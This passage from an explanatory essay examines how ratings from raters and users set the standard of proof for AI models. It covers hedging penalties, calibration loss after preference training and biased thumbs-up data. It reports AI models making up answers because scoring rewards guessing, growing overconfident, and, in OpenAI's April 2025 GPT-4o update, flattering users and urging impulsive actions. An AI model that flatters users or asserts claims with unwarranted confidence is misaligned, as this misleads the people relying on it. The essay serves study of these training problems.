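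Ratings by the public suggest as much. On the social media platform X, users write Community Notes, short corrections attached to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, analysed 108,169 such ratings from 42,521 people. After allowing for raters' politics and differences between notes, their results imply that differences in how generous raters are overall account for about 16 per cent of the remaining variance, nearly seven times the physicians' figure. The comparison is loose because "helpful" doesn't mean "true", and these raters chose what to rate and supplied only two or three ratings each. But they had no common training and much less detailed guidance than the physicians, which makes them more like users who rate an AI assistant's answers with a thumbs up or down.

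### Lay crowds beside professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary people's judgements of truth with those of professionals, using 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, spending up to half an hour on it. 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each.

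The three professionals often disagreed. They judged each article true, misleading or false, or said that they couldn't tell. All three gave the same verdict on 49 per cent of articles, and they gave three different verdicts on 9 per cent. Their detailed accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. The average was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for other articles.

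Their agreement on the verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The HealthBench physicians' agreement was roughly 0.37 with the same correction. The similarity may be a coincidence because the tasks were so different, but neither group came close to unanimity despite its expertise.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the fact-checkers' results. After a trial round of 20 articles, the researchers had them discuss their larger disagreements and found reasoned differences of opinion rather than misunderstandings or sloppy work. People may reasonably differ on whether an article is misleading when its facts are accurate but it suggests something false. This is the best evidence here that careful people with the same material can set different standards for calling a claim true. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from different standards and how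 much from different views of the evidence.

Individual lay raters often got articles wrong, but the average rating from a small group was close to the fact-checkers' average. When the publisher's name was visible, the average from eight people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. Without the name, 12 people reached 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below the correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves. With 22 people and the publisher's name, the correlation rose to 0.66.

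The comparison slightly favors the crowd because an average of three fact-checkers' scores contains less individual error than one fact-checker's scores, which makes it easier to match. Adjusting for this lowers the eight-person crowd's 0.58 to about 0.50 against a typical single fact-checker. The crowd still comes surprisingly close, given that its members had done no research.

Crowds also had the most trouble with articles that professional fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a large enough crowd rated the true one higher at least 90 per cent of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, and 74 to 78 per cent of the time if they had not. So some of the disagreement comes from the articles themselves, since one that divides three fact-checkers is likely to be hard for anyone to judge.

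Even after averaging a crowd's ratings, someone must decide how high the average has to be before an article counts as true. In this study the most accurate cutoff was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Accuracy here means agreement with the fact-checkers' majority verdict, so the cutoff reproduces the professionals' standard of proof rather than the crowd's.

### How politics affects ratings

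Allen and colleagues found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles, but warned that the sample did not represent the country. A group made up only of Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced group of the same size.

Republicans and Democrats could differ in how well they tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination) or in how inclined they are to call a headline true (the criterion). The meta-analysis *Susceptibility to online misinformation* reports mainly a difference in discrimination. Republicans were worse at it than Democrats, and only slightly more inclined to call a headline true. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports much the same pattern. By contrast, when a headline fit people's politics, they were more inclined to call it true, but there was no credible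 effect on their discrimination.

With statements by politicians, too, how well a statement fits people's politics affects their readiness to believe it much more than their ability to tell true statements from false. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* puts the effect at about 0.66 on readiness to believe and only about 0.08 on telling true from false. But in one experiment in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers showed no detectable tendency to favour statements from the party they sided with, possibly because some of the parties were unfamiliar to them.

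These findings concern people judging news and politicians. Researchers studying answers from AI models have more often asked about political slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions, but Republicans saw a stronger lean.

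In a later round that Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, each party's supporters gave higher quality ratings than other people did to answers slanted their way, but both parties and independents rated unslanted answers much higher still. A rater pool's politics might therefore matter less than one would fear. However, the questions were about matters such as the death penalty, where favouring balance is sensible because people can agree on the facts and still disagree. On a factual question with strong evidence on one side, the same preference would raise the standard of proof for a well-supported claim, and Hall warns that what people find neutral may not be correct.

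Ratings of Community Notes come closer to judgments of factual accuracy. Li and Bakker built an AI system that wrote notes on misleading posts, and compared ratings of its notes with ratings of human-written ones. They grouped raters by a score that X calculates from their past ratings and that closely follows political leaning. The table gives average ratings estimated from their results, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

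| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Left-leaning and neutral raters clearly preferred the AI's notes to human ones, while right-leaning raters showed little preference. The gap between left and right was about 3 points for human notes and 11 for the AI's. The choice of sources may explain this. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as human writers did, while human writers relied much more on posts from X. If right-leaning raters trust established news outlets less, the gap would reflect a disagreement over which evidence counts. The AI's notes were also labeled as AI-written, so attitudes to AI could have contributed.

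People's reactions to an answer can also depend on which model they know wrote it. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by two AI systems, Perplexity and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines. Reactions to Perplexity did not. Paid raters usually don't know which model wrote an answer, but users who click thumbs up or down nearly always do.

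Raters' politics only partly explain their judgments about what is established, because the answer they are judging also influences them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Their trust in the headlines moved towards the chatbot's verdict, even when its politics were opposed to their own or its verdict was wrong. A rater who reads a confident answer before deciding whether it is correct may already have been persuaded by it, whatever her politics.

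### A political lean without political raters

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an assistant trained on ratings can lean left even if its raters did not. The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: claims drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and simple facts generated by AI. This training did not use any rater's political preferences. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

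The experiments used three sizes of Pythia, an openly documented base model, with each of the four datasets. Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size. It was strongest on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. These models were small by today's standards, so the result may not hold for current ones.

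Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the training data and found it in about 2 per cent of one dataset and under 1 per cent of the others. They removed it, but the lean remained. They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often, for example, a reward model could learn to mark down both. They trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words, and it showed a similar lean on the AI-generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so style is at best a partial explanation.

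The lean could also come from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model rated versions of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one rated versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Such differences persisted through a good deal of further training. Christian and colleagues studied words about achievement and relationships rather than left and right, so their results show only that the base model is a possible source of the lean. Fulay and colleagues could not rule it out because they used a single family of base models for their truth-trained reward models.

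The test statements may also contribute to the lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote both sides of every pair and may have phrased the left-leaning side more like a fact. On some topics, such as climate change, left-leaning statements may rely more often on claims that the evidence supports. That would not explain a lean on questions that are mostly about values, which have no correct answer for a reward model trained on truth to learn. Fulay and colleagues do not settle the cause. Until someone does, a model's political lean is weak evidence of its raters' politics, and even weaker evidence of how much proof they wanted.

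### What "likely" means to different people

Raters who agree about the evidence and the threshold can still disagree about an answer because they interpret its words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

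Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 such readings for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had four language models answer factual questions with varying degrees of confidence and took 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five Mechanical Turk workers scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded. To clean up the scores, the researchers identified a group of careful workers, calculated their average score for each level of confidence, and kept only scores within one standard deviation of that average.

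Only 12,762 scores, about a quarter, passed the filter, leaving just 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences with three or more scores. About two thirds of the scores would have passed if everyone's had followed the same bell curve as the careful workers'. Some of the loss was due to carelessness, since a few workers gave a flat refusal to answer the highest score for confidence. But a worker who sincerely hears "I believe" as near certainty would also lose her scores, and she might lose them under the agreement filters that developers apply to raters.

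Suppose two raters both think there is a 75 per cent chance that magnesium helps with sleep, and an answer says it is "likely" to help. The first rater takes "likely" to mean about 60 per cent and finds the answer too weak, while the second takes it to mean about 90 per cent and finds it too strong. If the alternative is a flat yes, the first may well choose that and the second the hedge. Their choices will look like a disagreement about magnesium, though they disagree only about what "likely" means.

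## How raters score doubt and confidence

Raters decide how much to reward a confident answer, how much to mark it down when they spot a mistake, and how to score an answer that hedges. Together, these decisions determine how probable a claim must be before an assistant asserts it, though raters rarely choose that threshold and developers may not have either.

### How scoring habits imply a threshold

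Suppose a model can either assert an answer flatly or hedge it. A confident right answer earns 1 point. A confident wrong answer costs $w$ points if the rater notices the mistake, which happens with probability $q$. If the rater doesn't notice, it earns 1 point, just like a right answer. A hedged answer earns $h$ either way. On average, then, a confident wrong answer earns

$$L = (1-q) - qw$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, asserting it earns $p + (1-p)L$ on average, while hedging earns $h$. Asserting pays better when

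$$p > \frac{h-L}{1-L}$$

The table shows the thresholds when a noticed mistake costs 3 points.

| Share of mistakes noticed ($q$) | Score for a hedge ($h$) | Average for a confident wrong answer ($L$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | −0.2 | −1 | 0.4 |

The first row matches the earlier formula for weighing errors, with a false affirmation three times as bad as a withheld truth. In the third row, a wrong assertion scores the same on average as a hedge and a right one scores higher, so the model gains by asserting anything that has any chance of being true. In the last row, even a slight dislike of hedges means the model gains by asserting claims that are more likely false than true.

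The raters in all four rows subtract the same 3 points for a mistake they notice. Raters who notice only half of the mistakes would have to raise that penalty to 7 points to bring the threshold back to 0.75, and raters who notice a quarter would have to raise it to 15.

This is a simplified model. Real hedges vary in strength, raters sometimes mistake a true claim for a false one, and the penalty for drifting from the base model keeps training from fully maximizing the reward. Raters also usually compare answers rather than award points, but that matters less because adding the same amount to every score leaves the threshold unchanged. The formula can show whether a rating habit raises or lowers the threshold, but it can't predict the threshold for a real assistant.

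Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". With $w$ and $h$ both at 0, the threshold is 0 even for a grader who notices every mistake. They argue that this is one reason models keep making up answers after later training, since a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

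### The penalty for hedging

The formula depends heavily on $h$, the score for a hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of it by searching four preference datasets behind an open-source reward model for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Raters marked down hedges, which appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. They did not favour emphasis, which appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones.

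That difference is small. Assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 53 per cent of hedged texts were rejected. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so some of the comparisons may not reflect human taste.

The reward model's preference was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged would make the plain opening win about 997 comparisons in 1,000. With β at 1, a 53–47 preference would lower the base model's hedging rate in the earlier example from 70 per cent to about 68 per cent, while a gap this large would lower it to under 1 per cent. The reward model was scoring fragments, which were probably rare in its training data, so it may penalise hedges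 less in full answers. Still, the figures suggest that a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one.

Later reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the right answer instead, the rate at which they ranked it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. These results are only indirect evidence about raters, because a reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model.

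Developers can also penalise hedges by accident. Hedges make answers longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty meant to curb long answers also removes hedges, though its experiments did not test this directly.

The trained models showed the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and found that the base version and the one trained on worked examples hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases. The version also trained with RLHF used emphatic phrases more often than it hedged.

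### Confident wording and unnoticed mistakes

Confident wording also seems to make raters miss more mistakes, which lowers $q$. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told several models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

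The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own check was not strictly unbiased, but it suggests that raters use tone as a clue to accuracy.

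This rewards a model for sounding sure as well as for asserting more. Suppose a noticed mistake loses 3 points, a hedge earns 0, and raters notice half of the mistakes in plainly worded answers but only 30 per cent in emphatic ones. A plain assertion then scores better than a hedge, on average, if its probability of being right is above 0.5, while an emphatic one needs a probability of only about 0.17. A model trained on these scores would score best by using its most confident wording even for claims it had little reason to believe.

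A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality. Their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, though good answers may simply tend to sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment in the same work, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. If raters treat a heavily hedged answer almost like a refusal, $h$ could be well below zero.

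### Calibration before and after preference training

If ratings reward confidence regardless of accuracy, preference training should damage calibration. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of this idea in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models scored the same answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether people had originally chosen or rejected that answer. They also asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. The models used a broad range of numbers before training but mostly high ones afterwards.

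*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model to separate the effect of preference training from that of earlier training. The base version and the version trained on worked examples were fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained with Direct Preference Optimization was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's proposed explanation is that the first two training stages use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate, while preference optimization does not. Calibration could therefore suffer even if the raters had no bias against doubt.

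More recent models still have the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, comparing each base model with its finished version in the usual chat format. Average accuracy rose from about 68 to 73 per cent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 percentage points to 22. The finished versions had been through all the later training, so ratings may account for only part of the change.

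Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in the same experiments. They presented an answer as either the model's own or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The model's confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when they presented the answer as its own, depending on how they asked.

Researchers disagree about whether training that makes a model's internal probabilities less accurate does the same to its stated confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites earlier work in which RLHF made the probabilities less accurate but the stated percentages more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that both were less accurate in the finished models. They asked about every option in a question, including the wrong ones, which is a severe test for a model that tends to call any answer it is shown correct.

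Human ratings are not the only cause of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems with automatic checks of correctness also made models more overconfident. These checks catch every wrong final answer but usually give no credit for admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmarks. They also cite evidence that preference training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A finished model may therefore repeat fewer familiar myths than its base model but still be too sure of the mistakes it makes.

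### Rewards for admitting doubt

Scoring can lower the threshold by accident, but developers can also try to set it on purpose, for example by rewarding models for saying "I don't know", which amounts to raising $h$. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), moderate rewards of this kind cut wrong answers significantly without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Another way is to let the user choose the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) put a target, such as 0.9, in the prompt and trained the model to answer only if its chance of being right was above that. The penalty for a wrong answer rose with the target. If every mistake is caught and a hedge is worth 0, the formula above gives a threshold of 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

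An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved much the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure largely to a routine step in the training algorithm. The algorithm generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Most groups had only one or two kinds of outcome, so most of the information about the target was lost.

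The method worked without the division and with adjustments to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. It was still wrong more often than a target of 0.9 allows, but users could adjust its threshold for answering.

Rewards for accurate confidence can themselves be biased. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses one family of formulas under which a model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. However, overstating that chance reduces its reward less than understating it by the same amount. A model that is never perfectly calibrated could therefore drift towards overconfidence.

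All of these methods require known correct answers, which nobody has for many contested claims. Leng and colleagues used raters' choices instead. They retrained the reward model to favour high stated confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers that people had rejected. Compared with ordinary training, this cut one Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. It worked because people's choices are a good guide to correctness in mathematics. If the question were whether a supplement works, the same method would teach a model to be confident in whatever its raters found convincing.

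### The same wording in different languages

Speakers of the same language interpret "likely" differently, and translation adds another source of variation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in both their languages, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer.

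People relied on replies with emphatic openings 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French, 62 per cent in German and 79 per cent in Japanese. The same people were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English.

Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" more routinely than English speakers, so these expressions are weaker warnings in Japanese. GPT-4o partly followed this custom. When the researchers prompted it to express its certainty, 59 per cent of the expressions it used in Japanese were hedges, while in English nearly all were moderate or strong. But Japanese readers discounted the extra hedging, so it did not protect them. GPT-4o's emphatic answers were also wrong more often in Japanese (15 per cent) than in English (11 per cent). Rathi and colleagues multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on emphatic wording, and estimated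 the risk of relying on a wrong answer at 11.7 per cent in Japanese and 7.5 per cent in English.

If an assistant used equivalent wording in both languages, readers would therefore treat more of its doubtful claims as established in Japanese than in English. In that sense, its standard of proof would be lower in Japanese. Ratings from English speakers can't correct this, because those raters judge how the English wording sounds. However, the study measured reliance, not ratings, so it doesn't show how Japanese raters would score a hedge.

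Who judges the English answers also matters. The Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors among InstructGPT's raters may have brought different habits of hedging to the task. Rathi and colleagues did not study speakers of Filipino or Bengali, so their results don't show whether any such difference raised or lowered the standard of proof.

### Whether raters are right to dislike hedges

Raters may have good reason to mark hedges down, because many hedges are uninformative. Tao and colleagues, whose dataset of confidence readings appeared in the previous section, also checked whether models' wording distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. They scored how confident the wording of each answer to a set of hard factual questions was. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-5, the right one sounded more confident only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than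 chance. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figure was 62 per cent.

Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised Claude Sonnet 4's figure to 82 per cent but GPT-5's only to 53 per cent. Tao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples whose wording matched how consistently it answered each question. Its figure rose from 50 to 73 per cent on one set of questions and from 48 to 58 per cent on a harder set. Models can therefore learn to hedge informatively, but the ones these raters see may not do so by default.

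The choice of hedge may matter even less than its presence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimated how confident 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were in their statements by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the original statement. Different hedges went with much the same level of confidence, and the level for a given phrase shifted from one task to another. Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently across tasks. For several of them, though, much of this consistency disappeared when statements with no hedge were left out, so a reader could learn something from whether those models hedged but little from whether they wrote "possibly" or "probably".

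Raters might dislike doubt itself, or they might dislike empty hedges. The counts from the preference datasets fit both explanations, since the hedged texts may also have been worse in other ways. Three kinds of experiment could distinguish between the two explanations.

The simplest test would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, and tell them whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues propose an ideal ranking, from best to worst: unhedged and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, unhedged and wrong. Raters who dislike doubt itself would put the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, as the reward models did. Raters who object only to uninformative hedges would have no reason to do this.

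A second experiment would vary how informative the hedges are. One group would rate a model that tends to hedge when it is wrong, and another would rate the same answers with the hedges shuffled at random. After each rating, both groups would learn whether the answer was right. If only the first group stopped penalizing hedges, uninformative hedges would be the better explanation for the penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that people can learn from such feedback. In a 50-question game where hedged answers were always wrong, players learned within about 20 rounds to ignore nearly every hedged answer and trust nearly every emphatic one. But when a few early emphatic answers were wrong, players did worse even after the wording had become reliable. Raters who never find out which answers were right might keep penalizing hedges long after the hedges had improved.

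A third test would compare a vague hedge with a specific one. "I'm not entirely sure, but magnesium may help" doesn't explain the doubt, while "Two small trials found a benefit and a third found none" gives the reason for it. If raters marked down only the vague version, developers could raise the scores of hedged answers by training models to give reasons for their doubt. If raters marked down both, giving reasons would not be enough, and developers would have to change the raters' instructions or how much the ratings count in training.

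## What a thumbs-up from a user records

A user who clicks thumbs up on an answer about magnesium asked the question herself, perhaps because she sleeps badly and has already bought the tablets, so she may be hoping to hear that they work. Someone paid to rate the same answer gets the question from a developer, with instructions on how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness. Nobody has told the user what a thumbs-up is meant to measure. She sees only one answer, nothing prompts her to check it, and she can close the window without rating it.

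If she does click, the developer learns only that she approved of something. She may have found the answer accurate, clear or kind, or liked hearing that the tablets were a good buy. She also can't know yet whether magnesium will help her. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it. Her thumbs-up would therefore stay in the data even if she were still sleeping badly a month later.

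A reward model can learn from such clicks by predicting them one at a time. If it gives an answer the score $r$, the predicted probability of a thumbs-up is

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

When scores are learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, 0 means an even chance of approval, whereas scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point. But the scores measure how likely an answer is to please the user, which may have little to do with how well the evidence supports it.

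A reward model can learn almost as well from single ratings as from comparisons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a set of comparisons made by paid raters, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to the rater's choice. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. Because the labels still came from paid raters, the test doesn't measure what changes when the person rating has a stake in the answer.

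### Who clicks, and on which answers

Most people rate almost nothing. Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand gets a heart in Meta's chatbot. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that about 0.6 per cent of replies from Cider Chat, a coding assistant, got a thumbs rating, spread over 2 per cent of conversations.

People who rate answers are unlikely to be typical users. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was weak, but daily users also have far more answers to rate. About a third of 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface had not known they could. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 AI products together with eBay and found that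 feedback tools were often hard to find and unclearly worded.

A few keen raters can count for a great deal. If a fraction $f$ of users rates $k$ times as often as everyone else, their share of all ratings is

$$\frac{fk}{fk + (1-f)}$$

If 5 per cent of users rate ten times as often as the rest, they give 0.5/1.45, or about 34 per cent, of all ratings. Suppose these users give a thumbs-up to every answer that says a supplement works, while the others do so half the time. About 67 per cent of the ratings of those answers will be positive, compared with just under 53 per cent if everyone rated equally often.

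People who rate often may or may not differ from others in their views about evidence. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses thumbs ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that some types of users rate more often than others, and that people who do some kinds of task may be more critical.

Users also choose which answers to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that Claude's users may be more likely to rate an answer that was notably helpful or notably bad. The effect on the totals can be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a system for which only 34 per cent of ratings were positive, although the corrected estimate was that 83 per cent of answers were satisfactory. If every thumbs-up came from a satisfied user and every thumbs-down from a dissatisfied one, dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to rate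 an answer.

The clicks alone can't show that this is what happened, because a system that satisfied 34 per cent of its users, all equally likely to rate, would produce the same mixture of thumbs. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated sparse ratings on a public dataset and found that corrections that used no outside information missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough knowledge of how often people click each thumb, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. Even a perfect correction would reveal only how many users were satisfied, including any who were happy with a false answer.

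This kind of selection could also leave hedged answers underrepresented in the data. If "the evidence is mixed" delights and annoys fewer people than a flat yes or no, fewer people will rate it, even if it serves them well enough.

### Errors that only the user can see

Developers still have good reason to want these clicks. A user who runs a piece of code finds out at once whether it works on their computer, which a paid rater may not be able to tell. Users also know their own towns, jobs and medical histories, the sort of context that DeepMind's raters often lacked. OpenAI considers thumbs data useful partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent things than GPT-3.5.

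Experimental evidence also supports this, though it concerns written comments. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked two models to improve them. Simulated user feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78. With comments from real conversations, the rates rose from 70 to 89 per cent and from 26 to 53. The figures for real comments are less certain because the automatic check behind them agreed only weakly with a human check.

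In real conversations where only the version written with the user's comment had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge would therefore lose some corrections. This may also help explain why training on users' comments gave mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), with gains on short questions but none on longer, harder ones.

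In a comment, unlike a click, a user usually says what was wrong. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the real comments, it judged only 48 per cent of them relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the rest were personal, such as a user's comment, after asking for a pasta recipe, that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down from that user would look the same as one from somebody who had caught a factual error.

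How much a thumbs-down reveals about accuracy also depends on the topic. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and users click thumbs down on 30 per cent of wrong answers and 3 per cent of right ones. About 53 per cent of the answers with a thumbs-down are then wrong. If many users dislike the correct answer and click thumbs down on 20 per cent of right answers instead, that share falls to 14 per cent. A thumbs-down could therefore identify broken code fairly well, but when the question is whether a popular remedy works, it could mostly mark correct answers that users dislike.

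### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and found within days that it had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory and more recent data. One of them was the extra reward based on thumbs data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. In some cases the model's stored memories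 of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general.

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers show how a new reward can outweigh an existing one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. A modest change in the weights can therefore favor flattery without anyone deciding that flattery is acceptable, and other changes to training could have a similar effect.

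OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched it despite these concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

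*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail on that choice. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and validating people in extravagant language, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem.

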